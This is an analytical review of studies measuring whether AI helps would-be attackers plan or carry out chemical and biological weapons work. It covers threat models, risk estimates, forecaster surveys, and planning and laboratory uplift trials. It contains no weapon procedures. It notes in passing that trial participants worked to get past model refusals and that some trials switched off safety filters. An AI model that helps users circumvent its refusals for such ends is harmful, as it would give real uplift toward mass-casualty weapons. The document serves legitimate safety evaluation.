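Even a useful AI system adds little risk if extremist groups do not want to use it to acquire chemical or biological weapons. In their CSIS brief, Byman and Subrahmanian argue for caution because many groups are divided, their members are rarely elite scientists, and testing a new weapon is costly and dangerous. Many ordinary attacks already fail because the attackers panic or plan badly, and better information does not fix either problem. Byman and Subrahmanian therefore expect AI to make low-level attackers modestly more competent, but not to cause a dramatic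 rise in sophisticated attacks.

They think states will be cautious too. A government that sponsors militants usually wants attacks that it can deny and that will not provoke a stronger enemy. It may also worry that a group with advanced AI will develop abilities the government did not intend to provide. These concerns should apply even more strongly to handing over a finished chemical or biological weapon.

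Terrorists seldom invent technology, but they are often good at using what others have made. The attacks of 11 September 2001 combined hijacking with suicide terrorism, two methods that already existed. Islamic State used social media more effectively than most governments did, partly because it had young members who had grown up with it. In 2023 Lashkar-e-Taiba, a militant group based in Pakistan, used a drone to drop one of its members into Punjab.

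Conservative groups may well adopt chatbots, because they are cheap and already popular. A group would not have to build its own. In May 2026, Byman and Subrahmanian counted 368,944 downloadable text-generation models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, though most are presumably far weaker than the leading commercial systems. Even a group that is very conservative about its weapons can be willing to plan with new software. Its conservatism would then keep the number of attempts low without limiting how much AI helped those who did try.

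Alexe (2026), in *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface*, argues that AI might let a chemical or biological plot advance further before anyone outside notices it. Security services have traditionally looked for visible signs, such as unusual purchases, suspicious laboratory work or movements of trained people. Alexe accepts that AI does not remove the physical difficulties, but worries that early learning and planning can now happen in private conversations with a chatbot, especially one that runs on the user's own computer.

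This is a good reason to expect fewer early warnings, but it does not mean that plots are harder to stop overall. Plotters still have to obtain materials and equipment, so the later warning signs remain. Those who use a commercial chatbot also leave a record with the company that runs it, which they would not do if they relied on a book or a trusted friend. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

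### Anthropic's threat model

Anthropic's February 2026 threat model for known weapons focuses on people with modest resources who attempt mass murder, whatever their motive. The company worries that a sufficiently capable model could raise novices to the level of experts, and that access to a chemical or biological weapon could greatly increase the number of people such attackers kill. It describes past attacks with these weapons as rare and limited in casualties, and considers the methods for estimating how much AI would change that highly uncertain. It still treats even a modest increase in risk as a high priority, because defences are hard to build and an attack might come with little warning. Anthropic developed these views in consultation with Deloitte, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and experts at an industry workshop.

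Anthropic ranks biological weapons above chemical ones based on expected harm, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. A very rare event can therefore make up most of the total. For example, a hypothetical attack with a one in 1,000 chance each year of killing a million people accounts for 1,000 expected deaths a year, while one with a one in ten chance of killing 100 people accounts for ten. Anthropic also thinks AI could remove shortages of knowledge and skill that currently hold back biological attackers, so more of the resulting harm would be attributable to AI.

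Anthropic's threat model also expects that a biological weapon would take months to make and that non-experts would need help with dozens of questions over weeks or months. Anthropic therefore worries most about ways of misusing its AI models that keep working throughout a long project without making the answers worse. It worries less about a brief lapse in its safeguards, because an attacker could not rely on one for long.

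Anthropic admits that this assumption might be wrong, and says it cannot take a confident view on whether a novice could get a detailed plan in a single session and then carry it out without further help. It expects its safeguards to reduce the risk in that case too, but is less confident that they would. The assumption also fits making a weapon much better than obtaining one. Someone who already knows a possible supplier might want help with only one message or decision, which could take just a few minutes.

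In Anthropic's threat model for novel weapons, a well-resourced team would have to attempt to develop one in violation of international agreements, succeed, and then deploy the weapon or release it by accident. Anthropic considers each step plausible but the whole sequence highly unlikely. If each step had a 10% chance, for example, the sequence would have a chance of one in 1,000. The company still prioritizes this threat because the damage could exceed that of any past pandemic.

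### From test results to estimates of risk

Anthropic's claim that AI could materially increase the likelihood of an attack relies on a report by Luca Righetti, a researcher at GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI governance. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) tries to work out how much more likely an epidemic is if a trial finds that AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus, a question that developers' tests leave open.

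Righetti restricts the question to one scenario, in which an individual or a group of up to five people makes a virus and causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. The attackers may share a terrorist organisation's ideology but cannot be acting under its direction, which excludes Aum Shinrikyo. His wider survey of possible threats includes stealing a pathogen and bribing or deceiving a supplier, but his estimate covers only attackers who make their own. He chose lone actors partly because they are among the least capable today, so AI could make a bigger difference to them.

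Righetti identifies three barriers that AI might lower: finding a suitable virus, acquiring the laboratory skills to make it, and planning the operation without being stopped. Many of the experts he interviewed compared these defences to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, that together stop most attempts. How much the risk rises when one layer is removed depends on how strong the others are, and removing two can raise it much more because the effects multiply, as they do when AI helps with several steps.

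His calculation has six parameters. It starts with the number of people in three groups: about 150,000 laboratory biology PhDs, 20 million science and engineering graduates, and 200 million others. He estimates what share of each group could make the virus and what share would be caught or stopped. He then estimates how many of the rest would try in a given year, the chance that an attack would grow into an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it did. His evidence comes from past cases, comparisons with other fields, interviews and a survey of forecasters.

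Righetti compares today's conditions with a future in which AI gives effective help with both laboratory work and planning, and nobody has added new safeguards.

| Righetti's central estimates | Without this AI help | With it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Biology PhDs who could make the virus | 20% | 40% |
| Science and engineering graduates who could | 1% | 11% |
| Others who could | 0.1% | 1% |
| Total people able to carry out the work | 89,000 | 981,000 |
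| Annual chance of an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the risk rises only about sevenfold because most of the newly capable people are graduates without a biology PhD, who Righetti assumes are less likely to try than those with one. He assumes that 0.3 in a million capable PhDs would try each year, compared with 0.03 in a million capable science graduates without a biology PhD, rising to 0.06 with AI. These rates have a large effect on the result, but there are very few historical cases from which to estimate them.

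The expected deaths are an average over many possible years. In nearly all of them such an epidemic would kill nobody, but in a very few it could kill millions, so Righetti's ranges are wide. His estimate of the annual chance with AI help runs from 0.15% to 13%, and the low end equals his central estimate without it. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the annual chance rose from 0.1% to 0.6% with AI help. Righetti estimates that expected deaths would reach 50,000 a year if AI also helped attackers find a suitable virus.

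Forecasters cannot check such estimates against experience within any useful period. If the true annual chance were 0.15%, the probability of seeing no such epidemic in ten years would be about 98.5%. If it were 1%, the probability would still be about 90%, so ten years without an epidemic would hardly help anyone choose between the two. Anterola and colleagues, who built an illustrative calculation for cyberattacks, found the evidence on biological risk too thin to support a numerical limit. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) places Righetti's work among several early and very different attempts to quantify the risks of AI.

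The method is still useful because its users have to state their assumptions. A reader who thinks Righetti overestimates how many graduates could learn the laboratory work can change that figure and see how the result changes. An analyst could also add a term for obtaining a weapon from a criminal network, but would first need some basis for choosing its value.

### What forecasters expect

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute of a larger group, made up of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading general forecasters. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The participants estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then revised their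 estimates for 13 hypothetical developments in AI, such as a model matching the best team of virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting.

The median expert put the risk of such an epidemic at 0.3% a year, or about one every 330 years. If AI matched the top team of virologists by early 2026, the estimate rose to 1.5%. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus, the estimate was 1.25%. That fell to 0.4% if society also kept the most capable models closed and protected against misuse, and required companies that sell synthetic genetic material to check their customers and orders.

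Most participants expected AI to reach the virologists' level only after 2030, but OpenAI's model o3 had already reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. When the experts estimated a 1.5% risk if AI matched virologists by 2026, they may also have imagined AI advancing quickly in many other ways. The figure therefore does not isolate the effect of passing one test, and is not necessarily what their estimate should be now.

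A later survey supports this caution. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, although AI had by then passed the test that earlier forecasts had linked to a fivefold increase. The comparison is only approximate, because the two surveys questioned different groups and the later one also counted outbreaks that caused at least $1 trillion in damage.

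The later survey was mainly meant to see how forecasters would respond to a laboratory trial in which novices attempted several tasks with either the internet alone or both the internet and AI. Before the results came out, the median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the three most important tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Virologists made the largest errors, predicting 40% for the AI group, while superforecasters predicted 16%. Forecasters overestimated how much AI would help people with laboratory work, after earlier underestimating how quickly it would pass a written test.

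Three months later, 65 of the 77 participants answered again after seeing the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Although the results were a large surprise, this small change is defensible because the trial tested models from the summer of 2025 and the forecast was for 2028. The participants also said that a future trial in which AI raised success from 5% to 25% would move their median estimate to 0.7%. But their median prediction for the AI group's success rate was only 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

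The forecasters disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. In the first round of the later survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a difference of at least 200 times. Their estimates became noticeably closer after they had seen the trial results and each other's answers, which may be partly because they had better information and partly because they didn't want to stand out.

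Righetti's estimates and the survey results do not confirm each other, though they look similar, because Righetti worked on both studies and drew on survey forecasts for his model. The outcomes also differ, because his figures cover deliberate attacks by lone actors that kill more than 10,000 people, while Parry and colleagues' definition of a human-caused outbreak includes laboratory accidents. None of these numbers is an estimate of the chance that an extremist group will acquire a weapon with the help of AI.

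## Trials in which people write acquisition plans

Righetti and other forecasters have to assume how much AI would help a would-be attacker. Planning trials offer some direct evidence. The organisers ask volunteers to plan how they would acquire and use a weapon, let only some of them use an AI system, and have experts judge how well the plans would work. The volunteers don't make anything, so these trials measure only the quality of their written plans.

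### How the trials work

The organisers assign volunteers to groups at random, because people who choose to use AI may already be better at research than people who don't. Random assignment tends to even out such differences, but reliably only in large groups. Everyone can search the internet, so any gap in scores should come from the AI system or from chance. Ideally the graders don't know who had AI, since a grader who expects it to help might mark those plans more generously.

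Hiding from graders which participants had AI doesn't remove every bias. In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), volunteers who could use GPT-4, a model from 2023, tended to write longer answers with more relevant details. OpenAI suggests that people using a search engine often find a detail without writing it down. An answer written with GPT-4 could therefore score higher for completeness even if the volunteer had learned nothing extra.

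The trials also differ in the kind of attacker they imitate. In a study for the research organisation RAND, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked teams of three to act as groups such as a doomsday cult and a domestic terrorist organisation. Each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan over seven weeks. OpenAI's volunteers worked alone, in one session of up to five hours. They completed five separate tasks, one for each stage from choosing an agent to releasing it. Each task involved a different agent so that nobody would learn a complete process. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented OpenAI from seeing whether people could fit the stages together into a plan.

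### Early results with models from 2023

The RAND trial's main comparison involved 12 teams across four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had a language model from the summer of 2023. Four experts in biology and four in security scored each plan from 1, for an unworkable plan, to 9, for a flawless one. Mouton and colleagues multiplied the biological and operational scores and took the square root, so that good logistics could not make up for hopeless biology. Scores of 5 and 1, for example, give 2.2 rather than their average of 3.

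Plans from teams with AI scored 3.30 on average, and plans from teams without it scored 3.52. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). No plan from either group was satisfactory. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the capabilities of the models of the time.

The trial was too small to support such a firm conclusion. Mouton and colleagues estimate that they could have detected a change of about 1.0 point, but this is roughly the smallest gap that would be statistically significant. If AI raised scores by 1.0, about half of trials this size would show a smaller gap and no significant effect. The published figures are compatible with anything from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8, and a gain of 0.8 would be more than a fifth of the average score without AI.

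The control group had only four teams, so one unusual team could also shift the result. One control team spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario and got the lowest score of the four. With that scenario excluded, the teams with AI would have trailed the control group by nearly 0.6 points instead of 0.22.

The results of three extra teams, which brought the total to 15, suggest that the choice of people mattered more than access to AI. Two of these teams had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and they received the lowest and third-lowest scores of all despite having AI. The third team, which was skilled at getting past a model's refusals, received the highest score, 5.24, but Mouton and colleagues attribute its success to careful reading of published research, not to the model. Its score may also be too high, because the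 experts did not discuss its plan as a group, a step that lowered the other plans' scores by more than 0.5 on average.

The teams used models with their refusals in place. Teams with one of the two models found it so unhelpful that they often went back to searching the internet. The result therefore partly reflects the models' safeguards and doesn't show how much a version without refusals could have helped.

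OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 people with at least one university course in biology, whom it called students. It randomly gave half of each group access to GPT-4. The biologists used a research version that did not refuse requests, while the students used the ordinary version. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, biologists with AI scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the difference among students was 0.25 points. The larger difference among biologists doesn't show that experts benefit more from AI, because the students' model refused some requests and they spent some of their time trying to get around the refusals.

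None of the differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. OpenAI measured five outcomes on five tasks for two sets of people, which makes 50 comparisons. At the usual 5% level, two or three of them would look significant by chance even if AI had no effect. Correcting for all 50 would lower the threshold for each to 0.1%. OpenAI notes that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only one tested.

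The correction reduces false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss. OpenAI notes that for a dangerous ability, missing a real effect may be much worse than raising a false alarm. Its trial could detect only very large effects, so the lack of a statistically significant result was weak evidence that GPT-4 was safe. Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing one main outcome in advance and publishing the range of effects consistent with their data.

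These two trials tested models that are now three years old, so their results cannot show how much current systems help.

### Anthropic's trial and its threshold

Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 times the control group's score comes from a trial it ran in 2025. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The AI groups used versions of Claude Sonnet 4 or the more capable Claude Opus 4, both without safeguards, and could use Claude's research tools. Anthropic hired the participants through the companies SepalAI and Mercor, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the key steps.

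| Group | Average score | Ratio to control group |
|---|---:|---:|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

People with Opus 4 earned more than twice as many marks as the control group, but every participant's plan had at least one critical failure, so none would have worked as written. However, an attacker with several months might find and correct mistakes that a volunteer missed in two days.

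Anthropic considered an uplift of up to 2.8 times acceptable, and one of five times or more a significant additional risk. The Opus 4 group scored seven points below the 70% needed for an uplift of 2.8 times. An uplift of five times would have required 125%, which is above the maximum possible score. Anthropic's alternative for the higher threshold was a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means a difference of 80 percentage points, it would have required 105%. With this control group, a low score could reassure Anthropic about a model, but no possible score could meet its standard for significant additional risk.

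How sure we can be that Opus 4 was below 2.8 depends on how precise the averages are. Anthropic doesn't define the ± sign in its account of the trial, and it could mean at least three things. It could be the standard deviation, which is how far individual scores typically lie from the average, or the standard error, which is how much the average would typically vary if Anthropic repeated the trial with new people. It could also mark a 95% confidence interval, a range that would contain the true average in about 95% of repeated trials. In a group of nine, the standard deviation is three times the standard error, so which one Anthropic meant makes a large difference.

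For each case, the table gives the range of true ratios compatible with the published scores at the 95% level, assuming nine people in each group.

| If ± means | Range for Opus 4 | Range for Sonnet 4 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard deviation | 1.8 to 4.1 | 1.2 to 2.7 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.6 to 4.9 | 1.0 to 3.3 |
| Standard error | 1.0 or more, with no upper limit | 0.6 or more, with no upper limit |

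All three ranges for Opus 4 include 2.8, so the trial can't show whether the model was above or below the threshold. Anthropic similarly said the result was too close for it to rule out the need for stronger safeguards. Opus 4 fairly clearly helped, because a gap of 38 points would be very unlikely to arise by chance. If ± means the standard error, however, the evidence that it helped would be borderline.

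Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 did not need the stronger safeguards. The trial clearly supports this conclusion only if ± means the standard deviation. Anthropic also tested an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the one it released. It had other test results to rely on, but the uncertainty mattered in practice because Sonnet 4 was still the most capable model that Anthropic offered with its lighter safeguards in February 2026.

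Changes in grading can also change the ratio. *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*, a summary posted on the forum LessWrong, gives that earlier model's uplift as about 2.1 times. The figure for the same model fell to 1.53 after Deloitte updated its list of criteria. A fixed threshold therefore means little unless the grading also stays the same.

Few developers had published anything comparable. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, compared seven developers and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic. It listed none for OpenAI despite the 2024 study, perhaps because it was looking at more recent models.

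### A larger trial that included chemical weapons

Anthropic gave priority to biology and ran no chemical tests of its own on these models, relying instead on analysis by the British and American governments' AI institutes. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers, from Amazon and the company Nemesys Insights, tested an unnamed model before its release. They report 527 volunteers, but their group sizes add up to 531.

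The volunteers in the chemical and biological parts had taken at least one college-level course in a relevant subject but had not completed a degree in it. Each played a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties at a public event. The organisers chose the agent and the target, and the volunteers planned the remaining steps.

One group planned for a day with the model and another without it. A third group planned without the model for a day, then used it on a second day to improve their plans. This let Gupta and colleagues test separately whether AI helps people write a new plan and whether it helps them improve an existing one. They describe the trial as randomised, and they tried to give each group a similar mix of experience with chatbots. At least two technical experts and two experts in terrorism or security graded each plan without knowing whether its author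 had used AI.

To count as "material uplift", an improvement on at least one measure had to be statistically significant and amount to at least 10% of the scale. It also had to appear in both new and revised plans. The researchers found material uplift only for radiological weapons, not for chemical or biological ones. Amazon then added safeguards and tested the model again.

They also set three other criteria. Nearly every volunteer's conversations met one of them, which was that the model gave any technical instructions at all. The table shows the results for the other two, with each threshold in brackets.

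| Plans made with AI | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share in which experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level | 69% (10%) | 19% (10%) |
| Average estimated chance of delivering the weapon | 11% (55%) | 7% (26%) |
| Average estimated chance of mass casualties | 11% (3%) | 2.6% (4%) |

A model can evidently give expert-level instruction without measurably improving the plans volunteers write. They may not use what it tells them, or they may find enough information on the internet without it.

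Requiring evidence that AI helps with both new and revised plans reduces false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss. If each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and the two were independent, both would detect it only 64% of the time. The rule would also miss a model that was very good at writing new plans but no use for improving old ones.

In the revised plans for chemical weapons, the terrorism and security experts saw an improvement that came close to the threshold. But no group revised its plans without the model, so Gupta and colleagues can't tell how much of this improvement came from AI. The volunteers who came back had another four hours to work and a chance to reread what they had written, which might have improved their plans anyway.

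The estimates of success are even harder to interpret. The researchers took their thresholds from the POICN database. Of 387 chemical plots whose perpetrators apparently intended to release an agent, 214 (55%) led to its use and 11 (3%) caused at least 100 casualties. But every volunteer in the trial was trying to cause at least 100 casualties, while many real plotters had smaller aims. That difference alone might explain why the chemical plans exceeded the 3% threshold. The calculation also includes only plans made with AI, so it can't show whether people without AI would have done just as well.

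On average, the technical experts gave the biological plans a 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties, while the terrorism and security experts gave them about 20%. Gupta and colleagues used the lower figure, which is reasonable because a plan fails if its science is wrong, and a terrorism specialist may not notice a scientific error. With the higher figure, though, the biological plans would also have exceeded the study's threshold.

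The trial's main advantage is its size. The next table shows the smallest true difference, in standard deviations, that each trial had an 80% chance of detecting, before any correction for multiple comparisons.

| Trial | Sizes of the groups compared | Difference needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mouton and colleagues | 8 teams and 4 teams | 1.9 |
| Anthropic | About 9 people and 9 people | 1.4 |
| OpenAI, for each set of volunteers | About 25 people and 25 people | 0.8 |
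| Gupta and colleagues, new chemical plans | 45 people and 92 people | 0.5 |

If individual scores had a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, a trial with groups of nine could reliably detect a true difference only if it were about 18 points or more, while the chemical trial could detect one of six or seven. Gupta and colleagues found no material uplift, and their result is therefore better evidence than the earlier null results, especially for chemical weapons. But it applies only to one unnamed model and to novices working alone, with one day to write a new plan.

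### Whether AI replaced a missing specialist

None of these trials shows whether AI could do the work of a specialist whom an extremist group had failed to recruit. OpenAI studied individuals because some have carried out biological attacks and because they can be hard to identify. It said it planned to study groups later. Gupta and colleagues tested lone actors in the chemical and biological parts of their trial. Anthropic reports participants' scores but not whether they worked alone.

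Mouton and colleagues tested teams, but they suggested that each of the 12 main teams include someone with relevant biology experience. The three extra teams lacked such experience and would have been a better test of whether AI can replace a missing specialist, but all three had AI, and no similar team worked with the internet alone. Two of them scored low, which shows that AI did not make them competent planners, but not how much worse they would have done without it. Testing whether AI can replace a specialist would require teams that lacked the same specialist, with only some of them using AI.

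Working in a team could reduce uplift, because a teammate may already know what the chatbot would have explained. It could also increase uplift, because a teammate may be able to spot the chatbot's mistakes. Several RAND teams found they had to check the model's answers, and one thought the checking cancelled out the time the model saved.

### Making a weapon or getting one from others

Anthropic calls its study an acquisition trial, but elsewhere in the same system card it describes the task as planning how to synthesise a biological weapon. OpenAI calls one of its five stages acquisition, but the example it published for that stage is also about making an agent. Gupta and colleagues asked volunteers to plan the production of chemical or biological weapons, so the task did not include getting a finished weapon from someone else. Volunteers did have to consider what people they would need,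 which could include accomplices.

The RAND teams had more freedom. One team with AI avoided some of the hardest biology by leaving others to acquire its agent, and concentrated on the rest of the operation. It scored 5.11 overall, the highest of the 12 main teams. It scored almost the same on biology as the team without AI in the same scenario, but 1.5 points higher on operations.

This result comes from only one team, and Mouton and colleagues found no conclusive evidence in the chat records that the model was responsible for the team's operational score. The plan also had to persuade only the graders. In reality it would have needed an outsider who was able and willing to help, and the histories of extremist groups give little reason to expect one. The result still shows why trials should score plans that rely on outside help separately. A team with such a plan can do well in a planning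 exercise without solving the scientific problems that the organisers meant to test.

The nuclear part of the trial by Gupta and colleagues came closer to testing this route. Volunteers played a black-market smuggler trying to obtain nuclear material and take it abroad, so they did not have to plan how to produce it. The researchers found no material uplift, and the experts put the average chance of success at 8%. The threshold was 17%, based on 23 known thefts or illicit transfers. The authorities recovered the material in 19 of them. Organisers of a chemical or biological trial could likewise score plans for obtaining a weapon, without asking anyone to contact a real supplier.

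A written plan would still be a poor test of persuasion, because the writer can assume that other people will cooperate. Former investigators could instead play the people a volunteer might approach, and be free to refuse, cheat or inform the police. The organisers could then compare how often volunteers with and without AI won the investigators' trust.

### Volunteers and extremists

Responsible organisers exclude extremists, even though extremists' behaviour is what they most want to predict. OpenAI accepted only American citizens and permanent residents who had passed a criminal background check, and taught them how to handle sensitive information. Gupta and colleagues recruited through professors, student mailing lists and social media. They invited more than 7,000 people and gave those they selected a one-page description of the attacker's life and motives. A law-abiding student who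 follows this description may still lack an extremist's commitment, contacts or experience of violence.

Commitment matters because a real attacker can keep working for months. OpenAI's volunteers typically finished in about three of their five hours, and only two of the 100 ran out of time. A short trial could overstate uplift, since more persistent people without AI might eventually have found what GPT-4 told others in minutes. It could also understate uplift if people with AI would have used the extra time to find and correct their mistakes. The trials don't show which effect is larger.

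Volunteers also get help that an isolated extremist would lack. OpenAI trained its volunteers to use language models, which should have made the models more useful to them. Gupta and colleagues gave everyone a completed sample plan and a structured form, and staff checked that no part was missing. This made the plans easier to compare, but it also gave the control group some of the organisational help that a chatbot might otherwise have provided, so the model may have looked less useful than it was.

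Volunteers don't risk arrest or injury either, so a planning trial can't detect the panic that Byman and Subrahmanian blame for some failed attacks. Fear may matter most when a plan depends on a stranger. A volunteer only has to write that they will find a supplier, but a real extremist has to decide whether to risk prison by approaching one.

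## Trials of laboratory and technical work

Planning trials don't test whether someone with a good plan for making a weapon could carry it out. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they set harmless laboratory tasks that require similar skills, or hard biology problems that people can solve on a computer. AI has helped novices much more with the computer problems than with the laboratory tasks, though all the published trials used models from 2025 or earlier.

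### Eight weeks at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial so far. Active Site, a non-profit, ran it in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025, and Righetti was one of the senior authors. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. The organisers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The organisers also switched off the filters that normally screen conversations for dangerous content.

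Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 sessions of four hours. They had five tasks, three of which formed a core sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The organisers told them what to achieve but not how, and let them try as often as they liked. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group each came from. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped to fund the trial. The organisers consulted their funders about the design but gave them no authority over it.

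Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered completion of all three core tasks as their main outcome. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five people without AI (6.6%). This result surprised the forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed.

AI seemed more useful for growing cells. In the AI group, 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group and 63% of the internet group succeeded, a statistically significant difference. That comparison leaves out people who gave up. Almost equal numbers did so in each group, but their reasons may have differed between the groups.

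People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps within the tasks, and at 21 of them a larger share of the AI group had got that far. This is weaker evidence than 21 out of 22 independent comparisons would be, because a group that leads at one step will often still lead at the next. The trial ended after eight weeks, and more time might have turned this progress into completed tasks.

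### How a null result and a positive estimate fit together

Hong and colleagues also estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The main result seems to contradict this because it uses very little of the data. It counts only whether someone completed the core sequence, so a person who grew the cells and then failed at the next task counts the same as one who achieved nothing. Only nine people completed the sequence, and two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

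To use the rest of the data, Hong and colleagues fitted one statistical model to all five tasks. The model assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are probably somewhat similar, so a result on one task informs the estimates for the others. It also accounts for differences in people's skill at laboratory work.

| Outcome | Success with AI divided by success without it | 95% range |
|---|---:|---:|
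| Core sequence, from the counts alone | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Core sequence, from the statistical model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical task, from the statistical model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The upper limit of 2.62 appears twice by coincidence. In the bottom row, the range has a 95% chance of containing the true ratio, provided that the model's assumptions are right. It runs from AI cutting success by about a quarter to more than doubling it, so it includes no effect. On the same assumptions, there is roughly an 85% chance that AI helps at all. The data therefore suggest a modest benefit but do not establish one, and they make a fivefold gain on a typical task very unlikely.

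This estimate is less trustworthy than one from an analysis planned in advance, because researchers who choose a method after seeing the results can unintentionally favour one that gives a more favourable result. Hong and colleagues tried several other versions of the model and got similar overall estimates, which reduces that worry.

The same few capable people tend to succeed at all the tasks, so success at one task is not independent of success at the others. It would therefore also be wrong to cube 1.42 and conclude that AI makes a three-task project 2.9 times as likely to succeed.

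The main result is more informative as a difference in completion rates than as a ratio. The counts are compatible with AI lowering the rate by up to about ten percentage points or raising it by up to about seven. The median forecasts implied a gain of 15 points, well outside that range. But the range just includes a doubling of the rate, because so few people succeeded without AI.

Hong and colleagues designed the trial assuming completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn large numbers of novices into competent virologists within eight weeks, though it can't rule out smaller effects.

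### A pilot with ten people

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no experience of laboratory biology tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, a task that takes about three days. Five of them, chosen at random, could use OpenAI's o1 model as well as the internet.

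Three of the five people with AI succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot was too small to give statistically significant results. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large in its favour about 26% of the time. Four successes against one would not have been significant either.

Participants who failed could try again, and one more in each group then succeeded, bringing the totals to four of five with AI and two of five without it, although the paper gives the second total as three. Biologists also helped participants who got stuck, so that everyone could attempt as much of the work as possible. This makes the comparison harder to interpret, because participants without AI could get some of the same help from the biologists.

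Romero-Severson and colleagues thought their task was too easy to reveal much uplift, since people without AI could mostly do it once they had some help. They recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI. The Active Site trial came close to meeting that standard, but its sequence of tasks was too hard, and almost nobody completed it with AI either. Ideally, novices would rarely manage a task alone but would often manage it with a really useful assistant, though it is hard to know in advance which tasks meet that standard.

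They also argue that such studies should focus more on observing how people use AI and less on statistical significance. In early tests, they saw a version of ChatGPT that worked with sound and video repeatedly tell people to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. Such observations can explain why AI helps or fails to help, but a developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how many more people would succeed with AI's help.

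### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found much larger gains on tasks done entirely on computers. Participants answered difficult questions about virology and molecular biology or solved design problems that required programming, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Across eight sets of tasks, AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%.

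Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (95% range 2.63 to 6.87), but these figures are odds ratios. The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, and for uncommon events they grow slightly faster than the chance itself. Accuracy rose about three and a half times, still far more than the estimate for a typical laboratory task.

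Only 57 people took part. Ten, with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. Comparing each person with themselves reduces the effect of differences in ability, but even a large number of answers still reflects the habits of only ten people. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without AI, and most completed a single task.

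Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four of the eight question sets, and novices with AI beat the experts on three. On questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while experts scored 22%. On a molecular biology test, experts scored 33% and novices with AI scored 25%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use AI. The comparison therefore shows that a novice with AI can outscore an unaided expert on a test, but not how either would compare with an expert who also had AI.

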